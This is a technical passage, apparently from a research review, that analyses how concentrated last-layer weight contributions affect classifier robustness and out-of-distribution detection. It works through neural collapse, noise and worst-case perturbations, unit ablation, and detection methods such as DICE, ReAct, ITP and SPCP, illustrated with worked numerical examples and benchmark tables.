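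This argument holds only at the start of training, because the weights soon become related to the labels. The formula still gives the effect of one image on an active feature later on. The image increases the feature if the unit's weight for the correct class is above the average of the unit's weights for all classes, weighted by the predicted class probabilities, and decreases it if the weight is below that average. Over many images, this should make units more active on the classes they support and less active on the others.

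However, activations inside transformer blocks are not the classifier's inputs. In a convolutional classifier, global average pooling should make exact zeros rarer. The ViT itself normally uses GELU, a smoother function that rarely gives exact zeros. Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU to make counting easier, and accuracy on a large version of ImageNet fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. They counted zeros instead of measuring concentration, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the original ViT had a similar pattern with very small values in place of zeros. Testing whether ReLU causes concentration would require computing the effective number for both versions.

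### How class averages shape the contributions

Late in training, many classifiers approach a state called neural collapse. The feature vectors of all training images in a class become nearly identical, and the class's weight vector points in the direction of their mean minus the average over all classes. Pernici, Bruni and colleagues (2021), in *Regular Polytope Networks*, give an intuitive reason for this alignment. A logit without its bias is the product of the weight vector's length, the feature vector's length and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so training can raise the correct logit by turning them towards each other.

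Let μ_ik be the mean of feature i for class k, and m_i its average over all classes. Under neural collapse, h_i(x) = μ_ik for an image of class k, and W_ik = s (μ_ik − m_i) for some positive number s. Measured from the average feature, the contribution is then

W_ik (h_i(x) − m_i) = s (μ_ik − m_i)²

Contributions are concentrated if the class mean differs strongly from the overall average in only a few units. Because the differences are squared, the contributions are more uneven than the differences themselves. For example, differences of 4, 2 and 1 have an effective number of 2.33, while their squares have an effective number of 1.62.

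Neural collapse doesn't determine how many units carry the difference. Consider two layouts of four classes over four units:

| Class | Features, one unit per class | Features, shared units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |

Subtracting the averages leaves the class means with the same lengths and pairwise angles in both layouts. With s = 1 and suitable biases, both layouts give a logit of 3 for the correct class and −1 for the other three. But with the averages as the baseline, the effective number for the correct logit is 1.71 in the first layout and 3 in the second. With zero as the baseline, it is 1 for every class in the first layout, and in the second it is 3 for class 1 and 1 for the rest. Training could reach neural collapse with either layout, so other influences, such as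 ReLU or weight decay, would have to favour one of them.

### Do the features or the weights cause it?

One way to separate the two is to fix the classifier weights before training and train only the rest of the network. *Fix your classifier* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2018) found that this barely affects the accuracy of image classifiers.

| Network | Dataset | Learned weights | Fixed weights |
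|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

The fixed weights they propose are either random vectors at right angles to each other or taken from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1. They don't say which kind produced the accuracies above, so these results don't show that weights of equal size work as well as learned ones.

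Pernici and colleagues also report no loss of accuracy with fixed weights. *Fix Your Features* (2019) describes two of their designs. One places the class vectors on the coordinate axes, two to an axis, in opposite directions, so each class has a single nonzero weight and the effective number of every logit is 1. The other places them at the corners of a cube, so all weights have the same size. If both designs are as accurate as learned weights, good accuracy doesn't require the classifier weights to be either concentrated or spread out. But the designs can also differ in the number of features, since ten classes need at least five with the axes and at least four with the cube.

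All weights in a Hadamard classifier have the same size, so any concentration has to come from the features, and the effective number of each logit equals that of the feature vector. In the five-unit example, weights of +1 and −1 would raise the effective number for A from 2.06 to 2.65. In the null model of random weights and features, equal-sized weights would raise the effective number from 20% to 32% of the units.

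A trained network could spread its contributions further. If the units with a weight of +1 for the correct class were equally active and all others were off, half of the units, or about 1,024 in a ResNet-50, would contribute equally. But the features could also remain uneven, and Hoffer and colleagues don't report how uneven they became. Their method scales each feature vector to length 1, which multiplies all contributions by the same factor and so doesn't change the effective number.

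Fixed weights work less well when the classes are closely related. In a language model, where each word is a class, random fixed weights performed poorly. Fixed weights based on word meanings did better, but still worse than learned weights. Their perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, was 81.2, compared with 74.1 for learned weights. Hoffer and colleagues suggest that the weights need to reflect similarities between words.

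For image classifiers, one could train the same network twice, once with learned classifier weights and once with Hadamard weights, and compare the effective numbers on the same images. If they were about equal, uneven features would be enough to explain the concentration. If the effective number were much lower with learned weights, those weights would be adding to the concentration, as the squared differences under neural collapse suggest.

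## When does reliance on few weights make a prediction fragile?

Xu and Yang's claim that a few dominant weights make a classifier brittle is true only for some disturbances. Spreading the same logit over many weights can protect it very well against a fault in one unit and fairly well against independent noise, but gives no protection against a small shift that pushes every unit in the worst direction.

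### Three kinds of disturbance

If the features change by δ_1, δ_2 and so on, the logit of class k changes by

W_1k δ_1 + W_2k δ_2 + … + W_Dk δ_D

How large this sum can get depends on a different property of the weights for each kind of disturbance.

| Disturbance | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| One unit changes by at most δ | At most δ × the largest absolute weight |
| Every unit receives independent noise of size σ | A spread of σ × the root of the summed squared weights |
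| Every unit shifts by at most ε, in the worst direction | ε × the sum of the absolute weights |

"Size" and "spread" mean the standard deviation. Noise does less harm than a worst-case shift because independent errors partly cancel. The same formulas apply to the margin between classes A and B, with W_iA − W_iB in place of W_ik. The prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

Suppose 100 features all equal 1 and a logit equals 10. The classifier can produce this logit with a single weight of 10 or with 100 weights of 0.1.

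| Disturbance | One weight of 10 | 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The unit with the largest weight rises by 5 | +50 | +0.5 |
| Independent noise of size 1 in every unit | Spread of 10 | Spread of 1 |
| Worst-case shift of 0.5 in every unit | +5 | +5 |

The first row assumes that the misfiring unit is the important one. If the unit that rises by 5 is equally likely to be any of the 100, the average change in the logit is 0.5 for both classifiers. With the single weight of 10, the logit jumps by 50 in 1% of cases and stays the same in the rest, while with equal weights it always rises by 0.5.

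Whether the concentrated or the even classifier is worse depends on the margin. The concentrated classifier makes an error in 1% of cases whether the correct class is ahead by 3 points or by 0.3, while the even classifier never makes an error at 3 points and always does at 0.3. Xu and Yang's argument therefore needs an estimate of how often, and how strongly, unfamiliar images trigger the dominant units.

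### Even weights can be worse

The worst-case shift has the same effect on both classifiers only because all the features are equal. With unequal features, protecting against one disturbance increases the sensitivity to another. In the earlier example, the logit has to equal 2 and the features are 2 and 1. The L1 penalty gives weights of 1 and 0, and the L2 penalty gives 0.8 and 0.4. Minimizing the largest weight gives two weights of 0.67.

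| Weights | Largest weight (one unit) | Root of summed squares (noise) | Sum (worst-case shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

Equal weights are the least sensitive to a fault in one unit and the most sensitive to a worst-case shift of both.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, choose a weight penalty to match the input changes a classifier must withstand. They use a proof that, under mild assumptions, training a linear classifier against worst-case changes of limited size is equivalent to ordinary training with a matching penalty on the weights. If the limit is on the sum of the changes, the worst case puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, so the matching penalty is on the largest weight. If the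 limit is on the change in each feature, the matching penalty is L1. L1 is therefore the best protection against a small shift of every feature, even though it concentrates contributions in a few weights.

The input can also be made sparse before it reaches a linear classifier, as in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018). The paper's analysis and its experiments on handwritten digits show that this reduces the effect of small worst-case changes to the input.

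### Shared noise and units without signal

Equal weights reduce noise by a factor of 10 in the 100-feature example only if the errors are independent. If the errors of every pair of units have a correlation of 0.2, the spread for the 100 equal weights rises from 1 to 4.6. If all units have the same error, it rises to 10, the same as for the single weight. Units in a trained network often respond to related patterns, so spreading weight over them probably helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

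Using more units can also increase the noise. Suppose we keep the single weight of 10 and give the other 99 units weights of 0.3 or −0.3, about half of them positive. If these units are equally active for every class, they carry no information about which class is correct. Their contributions nearly cancel, and the logit stays close to 10.

With independent noise of size 1, the 99 units add a spread of about 3 to the logit. This raises the total spread from 10 to 10.4 if the first unit is equally noisy, and from 0 to about 3 if the first unit has no noise. A worst-case shift of 0.5 in every unit now adds almost 20 to the logit instead of 5. A fault in the first unit has the same effect as before, because its weight is still 10.

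By the usual index, however, the contributions are much less concentrated, with their effective number rising from 1 to 14.5. Using more units protects a prediction only when the added units carry part of the signal, because the classifier can then produce the same logit with a smaller largest weight. Both the unimportant weights that Sun and Li blame and the dominant ones that Xu and Yang blame can therefore make a prediction fragile, depending on the disturbance.

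### When features disappear

If a feature drops to zero, the logit loses that weight's contribution. If a feature rises, the logit changes by the weight times the rise, regardless of the original contribution. In the five-unit example, unit 5 is off, so losing it changes nothing. But if an unusual image switches it on at a value of 2, A's logit rises by 6 and B's by 2. A plot of average contributions on familiar images can therefore miss a large weight whose unit is normally off.

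Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, studied the loss of features in linear classifiers, such as dead pixels in a camera or words that disappear from spam as its topics change. Their training method, FDROP, assumes that up to K features of each example will drop to zero, and that they will be the ones whose loss does the most damage. For a linear classifier, these are the K features that contribute most in favour of the correct class. FDROP looks for weights that classify the training examples well despite this loss.

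The researchers compared FDROP with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier with an L2 penalty on its weights. In an artificial task with 20 features, one feature was much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from a growing share of the test examples, the SVM's error rose while FDROP's stayed roughly constant.

They also trained both methods to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, such as 4 and 7, using 50 images of each digit. They then randomly deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. Over 12 pairs of digits and 20 repetitions, FDROP's error increased less than the SVM's. The best value of K was well below the number of deleted pixels, because FDROP is trained for the most harmful deletions and random ones do less harm. For example, the best K was 25 when 50 pixels were deleted from images of 4s and 7s.

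With so few training examples, FDROP's advantage may come partly from avoiding overfitting. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, FDROP beat the SVM at recognising spam even when no words were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that either the SVM had overfitted or the emails had changed over time. On a second collection, from one researcher's own mailbox, FDROP was better until about 20 of the 185 words were missing. After that, neither method did better than labelling every email as legitimate.

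### Limiting the largest weight

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) tested the largest weight more directly, on an Android malware detector called Drebin. Drebin is a linear SVM that represents an app by yes/no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The researchers trained the standard version and a version that keeps every weight within fixed limits, both with 30,000 apps and 10,000 features. They measured how much malware each version detected at the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps.

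The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the standard version and 0.5 in the limited one. When an adversary with full knowledge of the classifier chose the changes, detection fell to 60% after two changed features in the standard version and after fifteen in the limited one. The researchers call this roughly a tenfold improvement, although their figures give a factor of 7.5. The limits only slightly lowered detection of unmodified malware.

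Untargeted changes were much less harmful. Every classifier still detected at least 90% of malware that commercial software had disguised without using any knowledge of the detector. Relying on a few influential weights made the detector fragile mainly when the changes were aimed at those weights. Ordinary OOD images aren't aimed at anything, so the disguised malware is probably a closer comparison for them than the targeted attacks.

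A prediction can also be fragile when no handful of weights makes up most of the total. Among the features the paper lists, the largest share of the summed absolute weights in the standard version is 0.25%. If no other feature has a larger share, the effective number of weights is at least 400. Two changes were still enough to hide many malicious apps, presumably because those apps were close to the decision boundary.

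In their comparison of penalties, Demontis and colleagues found the same pattern for spam and malicious PDF files. They used 200 word features for the emails and 114 keyword counts for the PDFs, and simulated changes to a limited number of features. The SVM that penalises its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly in both tasks. Combining this penalty with L1 set many weights to zero and still gave reasonable protection.

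They also calculated an evenness index, the average absolute weight divided by the largest, which is 1 if all weights have the same size. On the PDF files, the mixed penalty had a lower evenness than the standard SVM but better protection. The researchers explain that the simulated changes could only add keywords, whereas the index treats increases and decreases alike. An index of concentration can therefore rank two classifiers wrongly if it ignores the direction in which features are likely to change.

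### Removing units from deep networks

In a deep network, the features also depend on training, so a unit can become important for reasons that have little to do with the last layer. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested how removing units affects networks. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly or entirely random labels. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them.

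The researchers then set increasing numbers of randomly chosen units to zero and measured accuracy on the training images. They used a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In all three cases, the networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster. On the digits and CIFAR-10, these networks were also more sensitive to noise added to every unit.

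This pattern may not require memorisation. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, with different initial weights, image orders and learning rates. The five that performed best on new images were more robust to losing units than the five that performed worst.

Morcos and colleagues call this sensitivity "reliance on single directions". Their explanation is almost the reverse of Xu and Yang's claim about a few dominant weights, though the name sounds similar. On their account, memorising a long list of labels takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so the network depends on more of its units, and a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be one of them.

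Removing units at random can't test whether a few of them dominate. If a network needs one particular unit out of 100, removing ten at random leaves it working 90% of the time, while a network that needs all 100 always fails. The second network looks more fragile in this experiment, even though the first relies on fewer units. Finding a dominant unit requires choosing which units to remove.

The experiments also show that training with a disturbance can protect a network against only that disturbance. Dropout switches off a share of the units, chosen at random, at each training step. Networks trained this way lost little accuracy until the researchers had removed about the same share of units. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand dropout by making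 just enough copies of each important signal.

In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their averages. Several studies of language models have found the opposite.

### Few units for one class

Morcos and colleagues also asked whether units that respond mostly to one class are especially important. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activation for its strongest class with its average for all other classes. The index is 0 if the two averages are equal and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. Removing highly selective units did no more damage to overall performance than removing other units.

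Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this for overall accuracy but found large effects on individual classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because a fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

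For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%. Zhou and colleagues also removed groups of units chosen to do the most damage to a given class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random groups of the same size had a negligible effect. The targeted removals are much better evidence of dependence on a few units than random removals can be, but they concern units in a hidden layer and don't show how an unusual image would affect those units.

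Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss to control selectivity, the degree to which units specialise in one class. Reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 did not lower test accuracy, and reducing it in a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet raised accuracy by over 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested. Units that specialise in one class are therefore not necessary for good performance, although ordinary training produces them.

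Their second paper from the same year, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, reports that discouraging selectivity during training made networks more robust to simulated natural damage to images. On Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-18's average accuracy on damaged images rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of damage. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 improved for 14 of 19 types. But the less selective networks were more vulnerable to small worst-case changes, which an algorithm calculates to mislead a particular network.

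The two effects resemble the trade-off between noise and worst-case shifts in linear classifiers. Selectivity also seems related to concentration. In the neural collapse layout from the previous section where each class has its own unit, every unit has a selectivity of 1. In the shared layout, the three active units have a selectivity of 0.5, and class 1 draws on all of them. But Leavitt and Morcos left the last layer out of their penalty and did not measure contributions to the logits, so their results support the general trade-off more than any claim about classifier weights.

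### One unwanted cue, many units

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for objects and backgrounds that ImageNet networks have wrongly learned to treat as evidence for a class. The paper calls these "spurious features", but we call them "spurious cues" because we use "feature" to mean one number in h(x).

In the hummingbird class, for example, 15% of the training images show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet networks classified them as hummingbirds. Some of these photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the networks still predicted hummingbird even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

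To find such cues, Neuhaus and colleagues took the contributions W_ik h_i(x) on the training images of one class and subtracted each unit's average contribution. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each direction usually combines many units. The logit is a constant plus one term for each direction, so the method divides the logit among these directions instead of among individual units.

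They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained to withstand worst-case image changes. For each of the 1,000 classes, a researcher spent about 45 seconds examining ten directions, with example images and a generated picture for each. After a second person checked the results, 322 unwanted cues remained in 233 classes. Most of them also affected other ImageNet networks.

These results support one part of Xu and Yang's account, that a picture containing no hummingbird can raise the hummingbird logit enough to determine the prediction. But reliance on one cue doesn't imply reliance on one weight. Suppose a cue raises each of the 100 features in the earlier example by 0.5. It adds 5 to the logit whether the classifier uses one weight of 10 or 100 weights of 0.1.

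Limiting individual contributions may not help either. With the equal weights, each contribution rises from 0.1 to only 0.15, so a cap of 0.2 would change none of them. But in the coordinates that Neuhaus and colleagues use, the same increase could appear as one large term. Their correction, SpuFix, works in those coordinates and removes the positive contribution of each unwanted direction, but leaves negative ones unchanged. They report that it makes networks depend less on the cues, with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

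The researchers used the directions to find the feeder photographs, so these photographs don't show how common the problem is among unfamiliar images. They also don't show how many units each cue affects. One could measure this by comparing contributions on pictures with and without the cue, then computing the effective number of the differences. A low number would mean the cue works through a few weights, as Xu and Yang's explanation requires.

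### Losing a weight in an earlier layer

Deleting a classifier weight has a limited effect because it changes only one logit. Wong and colleagues' ImageNet network still classified more than half of the images correctly after they removed the ten largest weights of every class.

A weight in an earlier layer can matter far more. According to *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), deleting a single weight can leave a large language model unable to produce sensible text. That weight is in an early layer, so changing it can affect every later layer.

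This can happen even when all the classifier weights contribute equally. In the 100-feature example, each classifier weight contributes 0.1 to the logit, so the effective number in the last layer is 100. Suppose that all 100 features depend on the same earlier unit, which receives its only input through one weight. Setting that weight to zero turns off all 100 features, and the logit falls from 10 to 0.

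A super weight is therefore not evidence that the last layer relies on a few weights, and spreading contributions in the last layer would not protect a network against losing a super weight. Deleting a weight also differs from feeding the network an unfamiliar image, which leaves all the weights intact. To find out whether such an image can cause similar damage, we would have to measure how much it changes the activation the super weight normally produces.

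## Does dropping or capping contributions help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Dropping or capping contributions can greatly improve OOD detection, but a method that helps one network can make detection worse in another. In Sun and Li's own tests, DICE lowered the average FPR95 of an ImageNet network from 58.41% to 34.75%. In a later benchmark, DICE raised the FPR95 of CIFAR-10 networks on near-OOD images from 61.34% to 70.04%.

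Researchers also disagree about which contributions to change. DICE and SPCP (Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns), Xu and Yang's 2026 capping method, are motivated by nearly the same plot of sorted contributions to the "airplane" logit in a CIFAR-10 network. Sun and Li, who proposed DICE, attribute poor OOD detection to noise from the many weak weights, while Xu and Yang attribute it to the few strong ones. Both problems can occur in the same network, but DICE bases the OOD score on fewer weights, while SPCP trains the network to use more.

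### DICE and the variance argument

DICE uses the thinned-out last layer only to compute the energy score. The original layer still classifies the images that pass, so classification accuracy doesn't change. Sun and Li chose how many weights to drop by testing on images of random noise, and settled on 90% for the CIFAR networks and 70% for ImageNet. Over six OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 26.55% to 20.83% for CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 49.72% for CIFAR-100.

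They explain the improvement by variance. Across OOD images, each unit's contribution to a logit varies, with some variance σ_i². If the contributions are independent, the variance of the logit is the sum

σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_D²

Dropping units removes their terms from the logit, so the OOD logits vary less and fewer of them should be as high as those of familiar images. Suppose the OOD logits are normally distributed around 5 and the detector accepts any image with a logit above 9 as familiar. Reducing the standard deviation from 4 to 2 then lowers the share of OOD images it accepts from 16% to 2%.

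Contributions in a real network are not fully independent, so the exact formula for the logit's variance includes a covariance term for each of the 58,311 pairs among 342 units. Sun and Li estimated these covariances for "airplane" on images of house numbers and found that most were close to zero. Together, the covariances among the units that DICE keeps still add 2.2 to the variance, compared with a total reduction of 4.6 from dropping the other units. In Sun and Li's measurements, the covariances make the reduction larger than the simple formula predicts, so correlation doesn't undermine the argument in this case.

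A more serious problem is that the simple formula predicts that dropping any units, even the most useful ones, lowers the variance. Sun and Li compared several ways of choosing the same number of weights.

| Weights kept | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.55% | 68.45% |
| Highest average contributions (DICE) | 20.83% | 49.72% |
| Highest and lowest | 24.25% | 59.93% |
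| Random | 62.12% | 77.48% |
| Lowest | 91.87% | 99.70% |

Keeping random weights or only the lowest-ranked ones should also reduce the variance, but both made detection much worse. The choice of weights therefore matters, and the variance formula alone can't explain why DICE's choice works. Lower variance helps only if familiar images keep their higher logits, as they did in the CIFAR-100 network. With all weights, the average top logit was 6.67 points higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. After dropping 10% to 90% of the weights, it was between 7.28 and 8.04 points higher.

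### Most of the gain comes from negative contributions

Most of the harm in Sun and Li's networks comes from the lowest-ranked 10% of weights, not from the weak ones. On CIFAR-10, dropping only that 10% lowered the FPR95 from 26.55% to 21.92%, and dropping 90% lowered it only to 21.76%. On ImageNet, dropping the lowest-ranked 10% lowered it from 58.41% to 40.25%, about three quarters of the best improvement they found.

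DICE ranks by signed contribution, so this lowest tenth contains the most negative contributions, while those near zero are in the middle. Sun and Li note that contributions at the low end vary strongly on OOD images, while those in the middle vary little. They also tried dropping the 70% of ImageNet weights that were smallest in absolute value, which leaves large negative weights in place. This gave an FPR95 of 52.81%, compared with 34.75% for DICE.

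Their explanation therefore holds for noisy weights, but many of those weights seem to strongly lower a class's logit. Calling them unimportant is misleading, especially because dropping the first tenth of the weights also caused nearly all of DICE's accuracy loss on ImageNet when the thinned-out layer classified the images.

Negative weights can also help a network recognise an unfamiliar image. In the five-unit example, unit 3 has a negative weight for A and unit 2 has a negative weight for B. An OOD image with features of 4, 3, 6, 0.5 and 0 has an energy score of 5.42, well below the familiar image's 7.29. Dropping the two negative weights raises the OOD image's score to 9.29 and the familiar image's to only 8.29, so the OOD image now looks more familiar.

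### Why DICE can fail

Xu and Yang report results for DICE on ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark that compares many OOD detectors under common conditions. On CIFAR-10, DICE was worse than the energy score alone for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. FPR95 varied considerably between runs, with standard deviations on near-OOD images of 4.6 points for energy and 7.6 for DICE. But AUROC on near-OOD images was also lower, at 78.34% for DICE compared with 87.58% for energy, with standard deviations below one point.

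On CIFAR-100, DICE raised the near-OOD error from 55.62% to 57.95% and left the far-OOD error almost unchanged. On ImageNet-200, it raised both errors slightly.

A different mix of OOD images explains part of the reversal. Three of the six OOD datasets in Sun and Li's CIFAR tests are LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN, which are scene photographs that OpenOOD doesn't use in this test. DICE did very well on them, for example lowering FPR95 on LSUN-Crop from 3.81% to 0.26%. But the two evaluations share the other three datasets.

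| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet-101, energy | DenseNet-101, DICE | ResNet-18, energy | ResNet-18, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 40.61% | 25.99% | 35.12% | 36.61% |
| Textures | 56.12% | 41.90% | 51.82% | 62.42% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 39.40% | 48.59% | 54.85% | 77.19% |

DICE helped the DenseNet but not the ResNet-18 on house numbers and textures, so the choice of datasets doesn't fully explain the results. It harmed both networks on Places365. Averaging over easy and hard datasets can hide such a failure.

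The networks differ in training as well as layout. Sun and Li trained theirs with a weight decay of 0.0001, a fifth of the value Xu and Yang describe for the ResNet-18, and with a different batch size and learning-rate schedule. Weight decay affects how large the contributions become and may affect how they are spread. The tuning also differs, because OpenOOD supplies real unfamiliar images for choosing a method's settings. Finding out which difference matters would require changing them one at a time.

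ImageNet results show that architecture alone can't explain the disagreement. In their 2025 paper, Xu and Yang give OpenOOD results for a ResNet-50, the architecture that Sun and Li used. DICE raised the near-OOD error from 68.56% to 72.43% and the far-OOD error from 38.40% to 41.83%. The evaluations also disagree on the energy score without DICE. Its FPR95 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, is 31.33% in OpenOOD and 55.72% in Sun and Li's test. Differences in how the images were prepared or selected may matter as much as differences between detectors.

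### Limiting unusually high values after training

ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li proposed in 2021, caps the features instead of dropping weights. It replaces each feature h_i(x) with min(h_i(x), c), where c is a limit chosen in advance. Capping a feature limits its positive and negative contributions to all classes.

Suppose an unfamiliar image drives unit 1 of the five-unit example to 10 and switches off all other units. The logits are 15 for A and 14 for B, and the energy score is 15.31, higher than the familiar image's 7.29. Capping features at 4 reduces the logits to 6 and 5.6 and the energy score to 6.51. The familiar image's score stays the same because none of its features exceeds 4. ReAct can therefore correct the error caused by an overactive unit without making the familiar image's contributions any less concentrated.

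LINe, a later method, prunes units and weights with low Shapley values and caps features. According to Xu and Yang, it is partly meant to make the score depend on how many features are active as well as how strong they are.

*Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes OPNP, which removes the weights to which the energy score is least and most sensitive. It then removes the units whose weights have the lowest and highest average sensitivity. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, removing only weights lowered the FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.00%, removing only units lowered it to 29.12%, and doing both lowered it to 25.93%. On ViT-B/16, the FPR95 was 32.09% with energy alone, and removing only weights lowered it to 24.49%, slightly better than the 25.19% from doing both.

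The researchers report that removing the most sensitive 0.5% of the ResNet-50's weights improved detection considerably. Removing the top 1% lowered classification accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%, while removing the least sensitive 40% lowered it only to 75.06%. So some weights that help classify familiar images can make unfamiliar ones harder to detect. This supports part of Xu and Yang's argument, but a sensitive weight doesn't necessarily make a large contribution.

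OPNP's results also benefited from more informative tuning than DICE's. The OPNP paper chose the pruning shares using 50,000 unfamiliar photographs from a larger version of ImageNet and what appear to be the same 50,000 familiar images as in the final test. To tune DICE, Sun and Li used only noise to represent unfamiliar images. The OPNP paper acknowledges that its method has no theoretical guarantee.

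ITP (Xu and Yang, 2025) first drops the weights with the lowest average contributions, much as DICE does, but averages each weight's contributions only over images of that weight's class. Then, for each new image, it sets to zero any remaining contribution whose Z-score (the number of standard deviations above its class average) exceeds a threshold. If a weight's contributions average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 1.5 allows contributions up to 2.75. A contribution of 2.8 would be set to zero, whereas a cap would reduce it to 2.75. If contributions were normally distributed, this threshold would also remove a weight's contribution on about 7% of familiar images of its class.

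This table gives the average FPR95 for the methods under Sun and Li's test conditions, with a DenseNet-101 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Method | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | Nothing | 26.55% | 68.45% | 58.41% |
| ReAct | High features | 26.45% | 62.27% | 31.43% |
| DICE | Low average contributions | 20.83% | 49.72% | 34.75% |
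| OPNP | Low and high sensitivities | 22.07% | 51.79% | 25.93% |
| ITP | Low averages and unusually high contributions | 16.72% | 35.03% | 22.51% |
| LINe | Low Shapley values and high features | 14.72% | 35.67% | 20.70% |
| ITP with ReAct | ITP's changes and high features | 14.50% | 30.13% | 20.39% |

Xu and Yang also tested ITP's two steps separately, which comes closest to a direct comparison of the two explanations on the same networks.

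| Steps used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.55% | 68.45% | 58.41% |
| Drop low averages | 21.29% | 53.60% | 33.96% |
| Drop unusually high contributions | 19.16% | 53.73% | 51.38% |
| Both | 16.96% | 35.03% | 22.51% |

Dropping contributions with low averages and dropping high contributions each help the network recognise unfamiliar inputs on every dataset. Dropping high contributions works slightly better on CIFAR-10, and dropping low averages works much better on ImageNet. Xu and Yang suggest that the ImageNet network's 2,048 units produce so much noise that it hides the high contributions until dropping the low averages removes it. Dropping high contributions does help more after the low averages are gone, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

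But an unusually high contribution can still be small compared with others. A weight that normally contributes 0.1 can exceed its threshold by contributing 0.5, while one that contributes 6 on every image never exceeds its threshold. ITP's second step therefore shows that removing unusual contributions helps, whether or not they are among the few largest.

ITP does better than DICE on OpenOOD. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it lowered the far-OOD error from 38.40% to 27.42%, but the near-OOD error fell only from 68.56% to 67.52%. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Xu and Yang report an FPR95 of 52.72% on near-OOD and 35.70% on far-OOD images. Both rates are lower than the energy score's but higher than the plain softmax probability's.

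### Capping contributions during training

SPCP changes the network itself. For each batch of training images, Xu and Yang take these steps:

1. Compute every classifier weight's contribution on every image in the batch.
2. For each image, find the value that separates the top ρ% of its contributions from the rest, and average this value over the batch.
3. Move the cap λ slightly towards that average. The new cap is 0.999 times the old one plus 0.001 times the batch average.
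4. Replace each contribution c with min(c, λ), then add up each class's contributions and its bias.
5. Compute the loss from these capped logits and update the weights of the whole network.

Once a contribution exceeds the cap, increasing it further doesn't raise the capped logit. Any further increase in the correct class's logit has to come from elsewhere, such as a weight whose contribution is still below the cap. SPCP therefore encourages the network to use more weights. It doesn't limit negative contributions.

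The cap starts at 1,000, so it has no effect early in training. One epoch, or pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, takes about 391 batches of 128 images. After one epoch, the starting value still adds about 676 to the cap, and this amount takes about 18 of the 100 epochs to fall to 1. Xu and Yang fix the cap at the end of training and use that value when they test the network.

With a cap of 3, the five-unit example gives the following scores. The unfamiliar image is the one that drives unit 1 to 10.

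| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Logits before capping | 7.2 and 4.8 | 15 and 14 |
| Energy before capping | 7.29 | 15.31 |
| Logits after capping | 4.2 and 2.2 | 3 and 3 |
| Energy after capping | 4.33 | 3.69 |

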